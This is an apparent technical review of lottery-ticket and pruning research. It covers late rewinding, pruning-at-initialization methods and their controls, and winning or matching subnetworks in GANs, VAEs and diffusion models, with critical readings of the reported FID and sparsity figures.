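If each copy misclassifies 8% of test images and the worst blend misclassifies 45%, the instability is 37 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable when its instability is below two points. If the error stays flat along the whole line, both copies have settled in the same valley of the loss surface. If it rises, a barrier separates them, and the random order of the data determined which side each copy ended on.

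Only LeNet was stable from its starting weights. For all the larger networks, blends of two copies trained from the start did no better than random guessing. These networks became stable fairly early in training. ResNet-20 did so after 3% of training, VGG-16 after 1.5%, ResNet-50 after 20% (epoch 18) and Inception-v3 after 16% (epoch 28). Copies made later have fewer steps in which to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the full training schedule no matter when they were made, and the results did not change.

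### Late rewinding

When the same analysis was applied to pruned networks, the subnetworks that matched the dense network's accuracy from their original weights were all stable, and the ones that fell short were all unstable. Lowering the learning rate or adding warmup, which Frankle and Carbin had used to make their tickets succeed, also made the subnetworks stable.

This suggested a change to iterative magnitude pruning called late rewinding. It saves a copy of the dense network after k training steps, and after each round of pruning it resets the remaining weights to their values in that copy instead of their starting values. With k = 0, it is the original procedure.

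Late rewinding produced matching subnetworks in every network that had failed before. The pruned ResNet-50 became stable when its weights came from epoch 5 (5.5% of the way through training), and the pruned Inception-v3 when they came from epoch 6 (3.5%). The dense networks did not become stable until epochs 18 and 28, respectively. The subnetworks matched the dense networks' accuracy when rewound to about the same epochs at which they became stable. Rewound subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 also fitted their training images perfectly, which they had not done from their initial weights. Their earlier failure was therefore partly a failure to train, which starting from later weights fixed.

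It is less clear that stability causes good accuracy. Randomly pruned versions of LeNet were nearly stable but still less accurate than the dense network, so stability isn't enough. On ResNet-20 and VGG-16, stability and good accuracy appeared at about the same step only over part of the sparsity range.

Late rewinding extended the results to ImageNet but weakened the claim. The original hypothesis concerns random weights before any training, so the rest of the dense network would be needed only to identify which weights to keep. A rewound subnetwork instead starts from weights taken after thousands of steps of dense training, during which the weights that are later pruned influenced the ones that stay. The ImageNet experiments therefore show that most of a network's weights are dispensable after a short period of training, but not that they are dispensable from the start. Sparse training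 still can't begin at epoch 5 in practice, because the mask comes from the end of a complete dense run.

Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling rewound subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) makes the same distinction and argues that the useful information lies in the mask together with the signs of the weights. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that later researchers found tickets in transformers by resetting weights to values from early in training. Gale and colleagues' negative result thus applies only to transformer subnetworks trained from their starting weights.

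### Pruning before any training

If a subnetwork can finish training alone from an early point, a cheap way to find it early would save most of the computation. Several methods try to do this before the first step by giving each weight a score and removing those with the worst scores:

- SNIP multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it and takes the absolute value. This estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. A weight of 0.2 with gradient −3 scores 0.6, while a weight of 0.5 with gradient 0.1 scores 0.05, so SNIP removes the larger weight first.
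- GraSP uses second derivatives to estimate how removing each weight would change the size of the gradient, and keeps the weights that help the gradient stay large.
- SynFlow needs no training data. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in an input made of ones, and scores each weight by its contribution to the total output. It repeats this over 100 small rounds of pruning.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared these methods with removing the smallest starting weights and with one-shot magnitude pruning after training. The methods that pruned before training generally beat random pruning, but none of them was best everywhere. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow kept full accuracy up to 59% sparsity, compared with 20% for random pruning and 93.1% for pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, no method that pruned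 before training kept full accuracy at higher sparsities than random pruning did.

Controls help to separate the possible reasons. Each one changes a single ingredient of a pruned network:

| Control | What changes | What follows if accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | Chance decides which weights to remove | The network has weights to spare at this sparsity, and the method adds nothing |
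| Random ticket | The mask stays, but the remaining weights get fresh random values | The particular starting values don't matter |
| Shuffled mask | Each layer keeps its number of weights, but in random positions | Only the share removed from each layer matters |
| Inverted scores | The method removes the weights it rates most important | The score does not identify useful weights |

When Frankle and colleagues shuffled the mask within layers, every method that prunes before training kept or improved its accuracy, and giving the remaining weights new values left accuracy unchanged. So the methods had only found good proportions of weights to keep in each layer. For magnitude pruning, even those proportions came from the standard random initialization, which gives each layer's weights a different spread. When all layers had the same spread, the method did no better than random pruning. GraSP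 kept its accuracy even when its scores were inverted, which casts doubt on the theory behind it. Networks pruned after training lost accuracy both when the mask was shuffled and when the weights were given new values.

Timing is part of the problem. When Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for longer before pruning, SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all became more accurate and more sensitive to the controls. However, magnitude pruning needed 25,000 steps of training on ResNet-20 to match the accuracy that late rewinding reached with weights from step 1,000. A good mask for those earlier weights already existed, but pruning by weight size at that step did not find it.

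Arora and Teuscher argue that SNIP and GraSP fail because they score weights one at a time, although the effect of removing one weight depends on which others remain. On VGG-16, masks from these methods were often worse than masks from magnitude pruning, even on the quantities that SNIP and GraSP are meant to optimise. Arora and Teuscher's method searches over whole masks, and its subnetworks lost accuracy under shuffling and inversion. A version that ran on untrained weights also passed the fresh-weights control, so starting weights can hold usable information about specific connections. With 0.7% of ResNet-20's weights left, their main version reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and late rewinding reached 68.3%, both far below the dense network.

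### What the mask and the weights each contribute

Kuhn and colleagues used both ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, in which every weight is a probability distribution with a mean and a spread. To see why some architectures depended more on the mask and others more on the starting weights, they shuffled the masks in three ways: across the whole network, within layers at one common sparsity, and within layers at the sparsity that iterative pruning had given each layer.

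On ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the third kind of shuffling and fresh weights came close to the winning ticket's accuracy, while the first two kinds of shuffling removed the advantage. Most of the benefit in these networks therefore came from how many weights each layer keeps. In the small vision transformer, any change to the mask or the weights greatly reduced accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks already have a structure suited to images, while a transformer has to learn it. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence is limited to CIFAR-10, a small dataset for a transformer. Their error bars show variation across repeated predictions by the same trained network, not across training runs.

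A mask can also fail with fresh weights because it doesn't match the positions of the network's units, even if the starting values are good. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so two networks that start from different random weights may learn similar units in different positions. A mask made for one then removes connections that the other needs. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* by training two dense networks, matching their units by how similarly they respond to images, and rearranging the first network's mask to fit the second.

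On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with 90% of the weights removed and late rewinding throughout, the results were:

| Subnetwork | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mask with the weights of its own network | 91.2% |
| Rearranged mask with another network's weights | 89.4% |
| Unchanged mask with another network's weights | 88.7% |

Rearranging the mask recovered only part of the lost accuracy here, but it recovered more in wider networks, where units can be matched more accurately. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy by nearly two points at high sparsity but still left a significant gap. So fresh weights do badly partly because the mask doesn't line up with them. The method requires training two dense networks and is meant to explain the failure, not to save computation.

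Adnan and colleagues also compared the predictions of networks trained repeatedly from the same ticket. These networks disagreed on about 3.5% of predictions, compared with 9.3% for networks from separate pruning runs. Training a ticket therefore tends to reproduce the solution of the pruned network it came from, which fits earlier findings by other researchers. This makes the lottery comparison less apt, because much of the ticket's "luck" is information from dense training.

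### Do large networks hold more tickets?

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks train well because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Johannsen still uses this idea, describing a large network as a search space in which training finds a good subnetwork. The ImageNet results fit the conjecture poorly. A ResNet-50 contains vastly more subnetworks than LeNet, but iterative pruning found none that matched the full network when trained from its starting weights. Pruning may have missed one, but the main evidence for the conjecture still comes from small networks.

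The most direct support comes from a small, artificial task. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained tiny networks to decide whether a logical formula is true. The formula consists of groups of four conditions and is true if all four conditions in any one group hold. They compared networks with the same number of weights in the first layer, and one with twice as many:

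| Network | First-layer weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 hidden units | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 hidden units, random mask | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 hidden units, ticket with starting weights | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 hidden units, ticket with weights from epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% |
| Dense, 32 hidden units | 512 | 77.1% |

Doubling the width raised accuracy by 6.4 points. A random mask on the wider network achieved nearly half of that gain without any extra weights, so part of the benefit comes from spreading the connections over more units. Frankle and Carbin had offered this explanation as an alternative to their conjecture when they pruned larger versions of Lenet. Using a trained dense network to choose the mask gave most of the remaining gain, as the conjecture would predict.

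The task is simple enough to see what the ticket preserves. A hidden unit can detect a group when its response to all four conditions is positive, and units that count against the answer use a different pattern of signs. Bebchuk and Shavit checked how close each unit's random starting weights were to such a pattern. In the ticket, 69% of the places where a pattern eventually formed had started with at most one sign wrong, compared with 55% with the random mask. Over the whole network, the share of these near-patterns was 37% in both cases, so the ticket had no more good starts than the random mask but had them in more useful places.

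However, dense training discarded many near-patterns, mainly in units where several were competing, and the retrained ticket often rebuilt a pattern in a different unit. Training the dense network involves fitting many patterns together without interference, which is missing from the idea that a single lucky subnetwork grows while the rest stays idle. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that their networks are tiny and that nobody knows whether the account extends to larger ones.

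*Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) studies another simple generative model, which learns from data produced by a "teacher" model of the same type. A subnetwork found by magnitude pruning at first learned faster than one with ordinary random weights, but this advantage disappeared as training continued. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes the same model and notes that in an oversized learner, only some units develop weight patterns that match the teacher's. These units resemble a winning ticket inside a larger network, but in the pruning experiment the starting weights affected how fast the model learned, not its final result.

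Another explanation of why size helps doesn't depend on lucky weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites a proof that if some narrow network can express the target function, then a typical larger network will generalise well, so training would not have to find a rare good one. Both explanations could be partly right. Separating them would take an experiment that changes the number of candidate subnetworks while keeping the width and the number of trained weights fixed. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes the evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis as "substantial but not universal", and treats the hypothesis as a regularity in the architectures that researchers have studied, not as a theorem about what can be trained.

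## Pruning and retraining GANs, VAEs and diffusion models

Two groups extended the lottery ticket experiments from classifiers to generative models at about the same time, and each described its work as the first of its kind. Both used iterative magnitude pruning and judged the images mainly by FID. They disagree about whether to prune a GAN's discriminator, and only one tested the hypothesis in its original form, with weights reset to their initial values.

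### A generator needs an opponent

A trained GAN needs only its generator to produce images, so earlier methods for compressing GANs pruned the generator alone. A lottery ticket experiment also retrains the pruned generator from the beginning, which requires a discriminator. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to prune the discriminator too, and whether to reset it to its initial weights or keep the weights it learned in the previous round.

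Either decision can upset the balance between the two networks. The discriminator may be too strong if it stays dense while the generator loses most of its weights, or if it stays fully trained while the generator starts again. A classifier doesn't have this problem because its training labels stay the same when it restarts.

The choice also affects what a sparsity figure means. If the generator and the discriminator have a million weights each, removing 80% of the generator's weights leaves 1.2 million of the GAN's 2 million, so the whole GAN is only 40% sparse. Pruning the generator alone can't make this GAN more than 50% sparse.

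### Tickets in VAEs and GANs

In *Winning Lottery Tickets in Deep Generative Models*, Kalibhat, Balaji and Feizi (2020) covered the widest range of models. They pruned each one for 20 rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time, to reach almost 99% sparsity. They ranked the weights of all layers together and ran every experiment five times. Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

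The table shows the highest sparsity at which they found a successful ticket. An autoencoder is a VAE without the random codes and the prior, so it can reconstruct images but isn't designed to produce new ones. A β-VAE multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term of the VAE objective by an adjustable factor β.

| Model | Highest ticket sparsity |
|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder | 89.2% (MNIST) |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 95.6% (CIFAR-10), 98.5% (CelebA) |
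| VAE | 79% |
| β-VAE | 86.5% |
| ResNet-VAE | 93.1% |
| DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN | 83.2% |
| SNGAN, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change | 89.2% |
| ResNet-DCGAN | 79% |
| WGAN, which uses a different loss | 73.7% (CIFAR-10), 59% (CelebA) |

Pruning reduced the SNGAN from 6.7 million weights to about 737,000, and the ResNet-VAE from 2.8 million to about 196,000. The winning tickets also reached their early-stopping point sooner than the dense network and varied less between runs than random tickets.

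Kalibhat and colleagues used late rewinding by default, so these figures don't test the hypothesis as Frankle and Carbin first stated it. In one comparison they also tried the initial weights, but weights from iteration 10 gave better FID at high sparsity. Their tickets are therefore matching subnetworks, and true winning tickets in these models probably can't be as sparse.

Their standard for success was also loose. They counted a subnetwork as a winning ticket if the same mask with fresh random weights did significantly worse. Meeting that condition shows that the starting weights matter, but the subnetwork can still fall short of the dense network. They also describe their tickets as preserving the dense network's FID, though they regard small changes in FID as having little or no visible effect and only changes well above 10 as clearly visible. The sparsities reported for faces also differ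 within the paper. The main text gives 83% for DCGAN and 89% for SNGAN on both datasets, while the appendix gives 80% for both models on CelebA.

Pruning only a VAE's encoder barely changed FID, even at about 50% sparsity for the whole VAE. Since the encoder holds about half of the weights, almost none of it was left. Pruning only the decoder, which generates the images, made FID significantly worse. Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that VAEs can train with extremely sparse encoders, but the damage may not have shown up in FID. They note that VAEs often have high FID scores because their images are blurry, and a VAE whose images are already blurry has less quality to lose.

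Yeo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Find Strong Lottery Tickets in Generative Models?*, found strong lottery tickets in generative models with 10% of the weights. The weights of such tickets never change, so the result doesn't show whether a sparse generator can learn from scratch.

### Winning tickets in SNGAN

In the main experiments of *GANs Can Play Lottery Tickets Too*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reset the weights to their true initial values, which makes theirs the stricter test. They used a ResNet-based SNGAN on CIFAR-10, removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round, and trained every subnetwork for as many epochs as the dense GAN. They report 95% confidence intervals from five runs.

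The dense SNGAN had an FID of 15.69, and a subnetwork counted as matching it if its FID was no higher. The table gives each method's lowest FID at any sparsity, meaning the share of weights removed from the generator, and the highest sparsity at which it still matched the dense network.

| Method | Best FID (sparsity) | Highest matching sparsity (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning, generator only | 14.19 (20.0%) | 67.2% (15.58) |
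| Iterative pruning, both networks | 14.59 (59.0%) | 73.8% (15.53) |
| One-shot pruning, generator only | 14.36 (36.0%) | 59.0% (15.33) |
| One-shot pruning, both networks | 14.52 (20.0%) | 48.8% (15.69) |
| Random tickets | 14.28 (36.0%) | 59.0% (15.33) |
| Random pruning | 14.57 (20.0%) | 36.0% (15.60) |

This GAN therefore contains winning tickets with about a third of the generator's weights, or about a quarter if the discriminator is pruned too. Chen and colleagues' text also gives a sparsity of "around 74%" for pruning the generator alone, but their table gives 67.2%.

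The random tickets, which keep the winning tickets' masks but start from fresh random weights, weaken the claim that the initial weights are essential. They still matched the dense GAN at 59.0% sparsity, and their best FID was within 0.1 of the winning tickets' best. Each round of pruning removes a fifth of the remaining weights, so the random tickets matched the dense GAN through four rounds, compared with five (67.2% sparsity) for the winning tickets and two for random pruning. Keeping the original weights therefore added one round, and choosing the mask well added two. A difference of a few tenths in FID could shift any of these limits by a round, but the pattern suggests that the mask matters more than the starting values in this generator.

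Random pruning also helps to explain why the sparse GANs beat the dense one. Removing a random 20% of the generator's weights improved FID from 15.69 to 14.57, about three quarters of the improvement from iterative magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. Some of the sparse GANs' advantage may come from picking the best of many noisy scores, though the confidence intervals show that some tickets clearly beat the dense GAN. Most of the remaining advantage comes from having fewer weights rather than from which weights are kept.

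### What late rewinding adds

Chen and colleagues also rewound the generator's weights to three points early in training and compared the results with standard pruning, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights and continues training the rest from their current values.

| Weights restart from | Highest matching sparsity | FID at 89% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 19.60 |
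| 5% of the way through training | 86.3% | 15.82 |
| 10% | 86.3% | 15.63 |
| 20% | 89.3% | 15.29 |
| Their trained values (standard pruning) | 89.3% | 15.22 |

The last row shows that a generator with about 11% of the dense generator's weights has enough capacity to match its FID. In the first row, a subnetwork trained from its initial weights needed about 33% to do so. Most of that gap closes if the subnetwork starts from weights taken only 5% of the way through the dense generator's training. The dense network therefore seems to help this GAN most at the start of training, as it did with the ImageNet classifiers.

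Late rewinding also explains why the two studies' SNGAN figures differ. Kalibhat and colleagues report 89%. Chen and colleagues report 67% to 74%, which rises to between 86% and 89% with rewinding.

### Other GANs

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on other GANs. The newer models include SAGAN, which adds attention layers; AutoGAN, whose three architectures came from an automated search; and DiffAugGAN, which randomly alters the training images to make better use of them.

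| Model | Dataset | Dense FID | Best subnetwork FID (sparsity) | Highest matching sparsity (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | CIFAR-10 | 57.39 | 49.31 (20.0%) | 67.2% (54.48) |
| WGAN-GP | CIFAR-10 | 19.23 | 16.77 (36.0%) | 73.8% (17.28) |
| ACGAN | CIFAR-10 | 39.26 | 31.45 (36.0%) | 79.0% (38.95) |
| GGAN | CIFAR-10 | 38.50 | 33.42 (20.0%) | 48.8% (36.67) |
| ProjGAN | CIFAR-10 | 31.47 | 28.19 (20.0%) | 67.2% (31.31) |
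| SAGAN | CIFAR-10 | 14.73 | 13.57 (20.0%) | 48.8% (14.68) |
| AutoGAN-A | CIFAR-10 | 14.38 | 14.04 (36.0%) | 36.0% (14.04) |
| AutoGAN-B | CIFAR-10 | 14.62 | 13.16 (20.0%) | 36.0% (14.20) |
| AutoGAN-C | CIFAR-10 | 13.61 | 13.41 (48.8%) | 48.8% (13.41) |
| DiffAugGAN | CIFAR-10 | 8.23 | 8.05 (48.8%) | 48.8% (8.05) |
| DCGAN | Tiny ImageNet | 121.35 | 78.51 (36.0%) | 67.2% (114.00) |
| WGAN-GP | Tiny ImageNet | 211.77 | 194.72 (48.8%) | 67.2% (200.22) |

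Every model has a subnetwork that outperforms it, but the highest sparsity at which a subnetwork still matches the full model varies widely. This limit is at most 49% for the five models with a dense FID below 15, and between 67% and 79% for most of the weaker ones. Better GANs may therefore have fewer redundant weights, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. GGAN is also an exception, with a poor FID and a limit of 48.8%.

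The largest gain in the table is the least trustworthy. A DCGAN on Tiny ImageNet improved from 121 to 79 after pruning removed 36% of its weights, which suggests that the dense DCGAN had trained badly and was therefore easy to match. The comparisons with random tickets and random pruning cover only SNGAN, so for the other GANs nobody knows how much of the result depends on the initial weights.

CycleGAN converts pictures of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, using two generators and two discriminators. Chen and colleagues found subnetworks that matched the full model at 67% sparsity for converting between horses and zebras, and at 79% for converting between summer and winter landscapes.

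None of this work involves GANs large enough to need a lot of compute to train. Kalibhat and colleagues leave BigGAN, a large ImageNet model, to future work because their method needs many rounds of training, and a single round for a model that size can take weeks.

### Pruning one network or both

Kalibhat and colleagues found that pruning both a GAN's generator and its discriminator beat pruning either one alone, and concluded that the two networks should be of comparable size. Chen and colleagues found that pruning the discriminator as well as the generator made little difference. Their best FID was 14.19 when they pruned only the generator and 14.59 when they pruned both. Pruning both was slightly worse at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity, where the pruned GAN matched the full one for one more round of pruning.

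Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups measure sparsity. Kalibhat and colleagues plot results against the sparsity of the whole model. At 40% sparsity, pruning both networks leaves each with 60% of its weights, while pruning only the generator leaves it with about 20% if the networks are the same size. They are therefore comparing a mildly pruned generator with a severely pruned one. Chen and colleagues compare generators of equal sparsity, which isolates the effect of the discriminator. In their experiment, a dense discriminator worked well with a generator a third of its original size, so the two networks don't need to be the same size, at least in an SNGAN.

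The discriminator's starting weights made a larger difference. When Chen and colleagues reset the generator to its initial weights but let the discriminator keep its trained ones, the results were much worse than when they reset both. They attribute this to the trained discriminator being too strong for an untrained generator, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' description of training as a contest in which both sides improve together. Whether a sparse generator is a winning ticket therefore depends on the discriminator it trains against, as well as on its own structure and initial weights.

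Chen and colleagues used the trained dense discriminator as a teacher by adding a loss term that penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output for an image and the pruned discriminator's. The pruned discriminator still started from its initial weights. With this term, they found winning tickets up to about 70% sparsity, and FID was lower at most sparsities than without it. Because the pruned discriminator also learns from the dense one during training, this is weaker evidence that a sparse GAN could have trained alone.

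### Moving tickets between models and datasets

A VAE's decoder and a GAN's generator both turn latent vectors into images and can have identical architectures, but they are trained with very different losses. If the same ticket works in both, it can't be specific to one training method and must reflect something about generating images.

Kalibhat and colleagues tested whether tickets transfer between generative models by finding one in a VAE's decoder and training it as the generator of a DCGAN, with a dense discriminator. At up to 80% sparsity, it performed as well as a ticket found in the DCGAN and better than a random ticket. Transferring a ticket from a GAN to a VAE also worked. They interpret this as evidence for a universal weight initialisation that could suit many generative models.

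The experiment doesn't establish that the VAE's weights contributed to the transferred ticket's success. It compares that ticket with the GAN's own winning and random tickets, but not with the VAE's mask and fresh weights. The success could therefore come from the mask alone, or even from the share of weights the mask leaves in each layer, which accounted for much of the benefit in some classifiers. The architectures were also the same, so the result doesn't show that tickets transfer between models that differ in structure.

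Chen and colleagues moved tickets between datasets and also tested fresh weights. They found masks on CIFAR-10 and trained the subnetworks on STL-10, another set of photographs, after shrinking its images to the same 32 × 32 pixels. The dense SNGAN had an FID of 115.3 on STL-10.

| Starting weights on STL-10 | Generator pruned (67.2%) | Both networks pruned (73.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original initial weights | 116.7 (matching) | 121.8 |
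| Fresh random weights | 119.2 | 113.1 (matching) |
| Weights trained on CIFAR-10 | 204.7 | 163.0 |

With both networks pruned, fresh weights did better than the original weights and better than the dense GAN. Fresh weights also did better with another set of masks at 73.8% sparsity, scoring 115.5 against 120.1 for the original weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original weights and the mask together fit CIFAR-10 too closely. Starting from weights fully trained on CIFAR-10 gave by far the worst results.

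The dense FID of 115 is very poor, and Chen and colleagues did not adjust the training settings from CIFAR-10. The FID gaps between original and fresh weights are all under nine points, too small to be visible by the other group's rule of thumb. The table is decent evidence that masks transfer, but no evidence that lucky initial weights do.

### Early-bird tickets

Iterative pruning of a GAN requires many full training runs. Work on classifiers found that the mask pruning would produce stabilizes long before training ends. Researchers can therefore use less computation by detecting when the mask stabilizes, pruning once and training only the smaller network, called an early-bird ticket, from then on.

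Kalibhat and colleagues applied this to DCGAN as follows:

1. Train the dense GAN and, at every iteration, work out which channels pruning would remove. A channel is the output of one filter, and the scale factor that its normalisation layer learns indicates its importance.
2. Compare the resulting mask with the masks of the last five iterations, using the share of entries that differ (the Hamming distance).
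3. When the distance falls below 0.1, stop and delete the channels.
4. Train the smaller GAN to the end.

If a network has 1,000 channels and successive masks differ in 80 of them, the distance is 0.08 and the search ends. The search usually ended between epochs 4 and 6.

Deleting whole channels also saves computation on ordinary hardware, which the scattered zeros of iterative magnitude pruning don't. Kalibhat and colleagues measured the difference:

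| DCGAN version | FID | Weights stored | Arithmetic operations in training | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 37.71 | 5.65 million | 11.2 quadrillion | 4,591 s |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 37.77 | 5.65 million | 11.6 quadrillion | 4,478 s |
| Early-bird ticket | 33.49 | 1.15 million | 1.3 quadrillion | 2,417 s |
| Early-bird ticket, lower numerical precision | 34.28 | 1.15 million | 1.3 quadrillion | 2,131 s |
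| SNIP | 56.02 | 5.65 million | 11.2 quadrillion | 4,689 s |
| GraSP | 65.53 | 5.65 million | 11.2 quadrillion | 4,603 s |

The early-bird ticket had a fifth of the dense DCGAN's weights and did slightly better, using about an eighth of the computation and about half the time. SNIP and GraSP, which prune before training, made the images much worse, in line with the results on classifiers.

The table doesn't include a DCGAN with the same narrow layers and fresh random weights. Liu and colleagues had found that for classifiers such a network usually does as well as the pruned one. If the same is true here, the dense GAN's few epochs of training only helped choose the layer widths. A narrow DCGAN that trains well from any random initialization would be evidence that the original was too wide, but little evidence that it contained a winning ticket.

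Chen and colleagues also pruned channels, but they trained the dense GAN in full before resetting the narrow one to its initial weights. Their pruned SNGAN matched the dense model with about a third of the operations. It beat the compression method GAN Slimming by 0.25 on Inception Score, which uses the same classifier as FID and is higher when images are recognisable and varied.

### FID on which images?

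A sparse GAN could have a lower FID because it generalises better or because it fits its training set more closely, so it matters which real images its output is compared with. Chen and colleagues' published code uses CIFAR-10 reference statistics from bioinf-jku's *TTUR*, the official code for Heusel and colleagues' paper. According to the *TTUR* documentation, these statistics were computed from all the training images, so the scores measure distance from the training set. Kalibhat and colleagues don't state which images they used.

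Chen and colleagues also measured precision and recall separately, which FID combines. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of the real images' variety that the generator covers. They report two weighted averages of these, the first favouring recall and the second favouring precision. The dense SNGAN scored 0.971 and 0.974, the ticket at 48.8% sparsity scored 0.977 on both, and the ticket at 73.8% scored 0.974 and 0.971. The sparse generators therefore don't seem to have achieved their FID by dropping some kinds of image. However, a generator that copied its training set would also have high precision and recall against that set.

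Neither study on its own shows whether a sparse GAN generalises better or worse than a dense one. Pruning may plausibly reduce copying, because a smaller generator has less room to store its training images, but neither study tested this.

### Tickets in a diffusion model

Diffusion models avoid the GAN's problem of an opposing network because they train a single network with a regression loss, but training them takes a lot of computation. Jiang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Successfully Applying Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to Diffusion Model*, note that a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), the standard early design, takes over two weeks to train on eight graphics cards for 256 × 256 pixel images. They used small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The DDPM's network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again.

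They pruned for 25 rounds and rewound the weights each time to their values 5% of the way through training. The first module lost 20% of its remaining weights per round, and each later module lost one percentage point more than the one before it. After ten rounds, a module pruned at 20% per round keeps 10.7% of its weights, and one pruned at 30% keeps 2.8%.

Jiang and colleagues chose this scheme after comparing pairs of tickets from the same model and finding that their early layers resembled each other more than their later layers did. They also argue that the network needs enough weights near its input to extract anything useful from a very noisy image. The second reason is plausible, but the first is less clear, because a layer being similar in two tickets doesn't show how many weights that layer needs.

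They report subnetworks at 90% to 99% sparsity whose FID on the three datasets is as good as the dense model's, and in some cases better. On CIFAR-10 the images still looked good at 99.4% sparsity. They also report that the tickets need 90% fewer arithmetic operations, although only hardware that skips zeros gets this saving.

The evidence for these figures is thin. The baseline is the dense DDPM, and FID is shown only as curves on a graph. The experiment includes no random tickets or random pruning, so it can't show whether the rewound weights matter or whether the mask does. It also has no version pruned without rewinding, which would show how much of the sparsity is simply spare capacity. Jiang and colleagues call the subnetworks winning tickets, but they aren't in the strict sense, because the weights come from 5% of the way through training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024),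 by a team that includes two of the same researchers, repeats the 90–99% figure in its account of generative models.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Denoising* (2023) uses the name in an unrelated sense. Its winning tickets are blocks of pixels in the random noise from which a trained diffusion model starts generating an image, and no weights are removed.

### Early-bird tickets in diffusion models

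The main successor, *Early-Bird Diffusion* by Whalen, Du and colleagues (2025), has better controls and less dramatic results. They looked for early-bird tickets in DDPMs by tracking which channels pruning would remove, as in the DCGAN experiment. With magnitude pruning, the mask settled by epoch 4 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 15 on CelebA. They estimate that the search takes 0.5% to 2.5% of all training steps.

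They also trained the missing control, which they call "Scratch". It has the structure that results from pruning a fully trained DDPM, and fresh random weights. Their pruning rates count channels, and removing half the channels removes about three quarters of the weights, because each weight connects two channels. These are the FID scores on CIFAR-10, where the dense model has 35.7 million parameters:

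| Version | 45% of weights removed | 75% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense DDPM (nothing removed) | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| Early-bird ticket, mask checked every epoch | 5.71 | 7.32 |
| Early-bird ticket, mask checked every step | 5.33 | 7.46 |
| Pruned structure, fresh weights | 5.45 | 8.47 |
| Dense DDPM pruned by magnitude, then fine-tuned | 6.72 | 15.23 |
| Dense DDPM pruned by Diff-Pruning, then fine-tuned | 6.32 | 10.68 |

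Diff-Pruning, a method for diffusion models, estimates how much the loss depends on each connection at different noise levels. The fine-tuned models were trained for only 100,000 further steps, compared with 900,000 for the early-bird tickets and the models with fresh weights.

None of the smaller models matched the dense one, even though they trained for longer (900,000 steps against 800,000). By the standard used for classifiers, none is a winning ticket or even a matching subnetwork. At 45% sparsity, fresh weights did about as well as the early-bird tickets, better than one and worse than the other. At 75%, the tickets were ahead by about one FID point. FID rises by more than two points at 75% sparsity, although the abstract describes the speed-ups as coming without any compromise in quality.

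With about three quarters of the weights removed, early-bird tickets and fresh weights scored almost the same on CelebA, but the tickets had a clear advantage on the three datasets of 256 × 256 images:

| Dataset and image size | Dense | Early-bird ticket | Pruned structure, fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | 5.03 | 5.53 | 5.57 |
| LSUN Church, 256 × 256 | 26.58 | 37.60 | 54.18 |
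| LSUN Bedroom, 256 × 256 | 45.37 | 81.60 | 217.07 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 34.80 | 36.18 | 43.10 |

Only the ImageNet ticket scored close to its dense model. That experiment used a latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. The dense models themselves scored poorly on the 256-pixel datasets, which may be partly because Whalen and colleagues cut the batch size from 64 to 8 to fit the training on one graphics card. The score of 217 for fresh weights on bedrooms looks like a failed training run. The early-bird and "Scratch" masks also come from different stages of training, so the gap between their scores reflects both the weights and the masks.

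These results are hard to reconcile with 99% sparsity at no loss of quality. Part of the difference must come from the kind of pruning. Removing individual weights is less disruptive than removing whole channels, and pruning over 25 rounds with rewinding allows many more chances to correct errors than pruning once. But without the controls for the earlier study, a gap this large is a reason to treat the 99% figure with caution.

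A diffusion model, unlike a GAN, calls the same network hundreds of times to generate an image, and the steps near the finished image are much harder for the network than those where the image is almost pure noise. Whalen and colleagues therefore also drew a separate early-bird ticket for each of three overlapping ranges of noise, pruning 30% of the channels for the least noisy steps, 60% for the middle ones and 80% for the noisiest. They trained the three subnetworks in parallel for 200,000 training steps each and used them in turn to generate an image.

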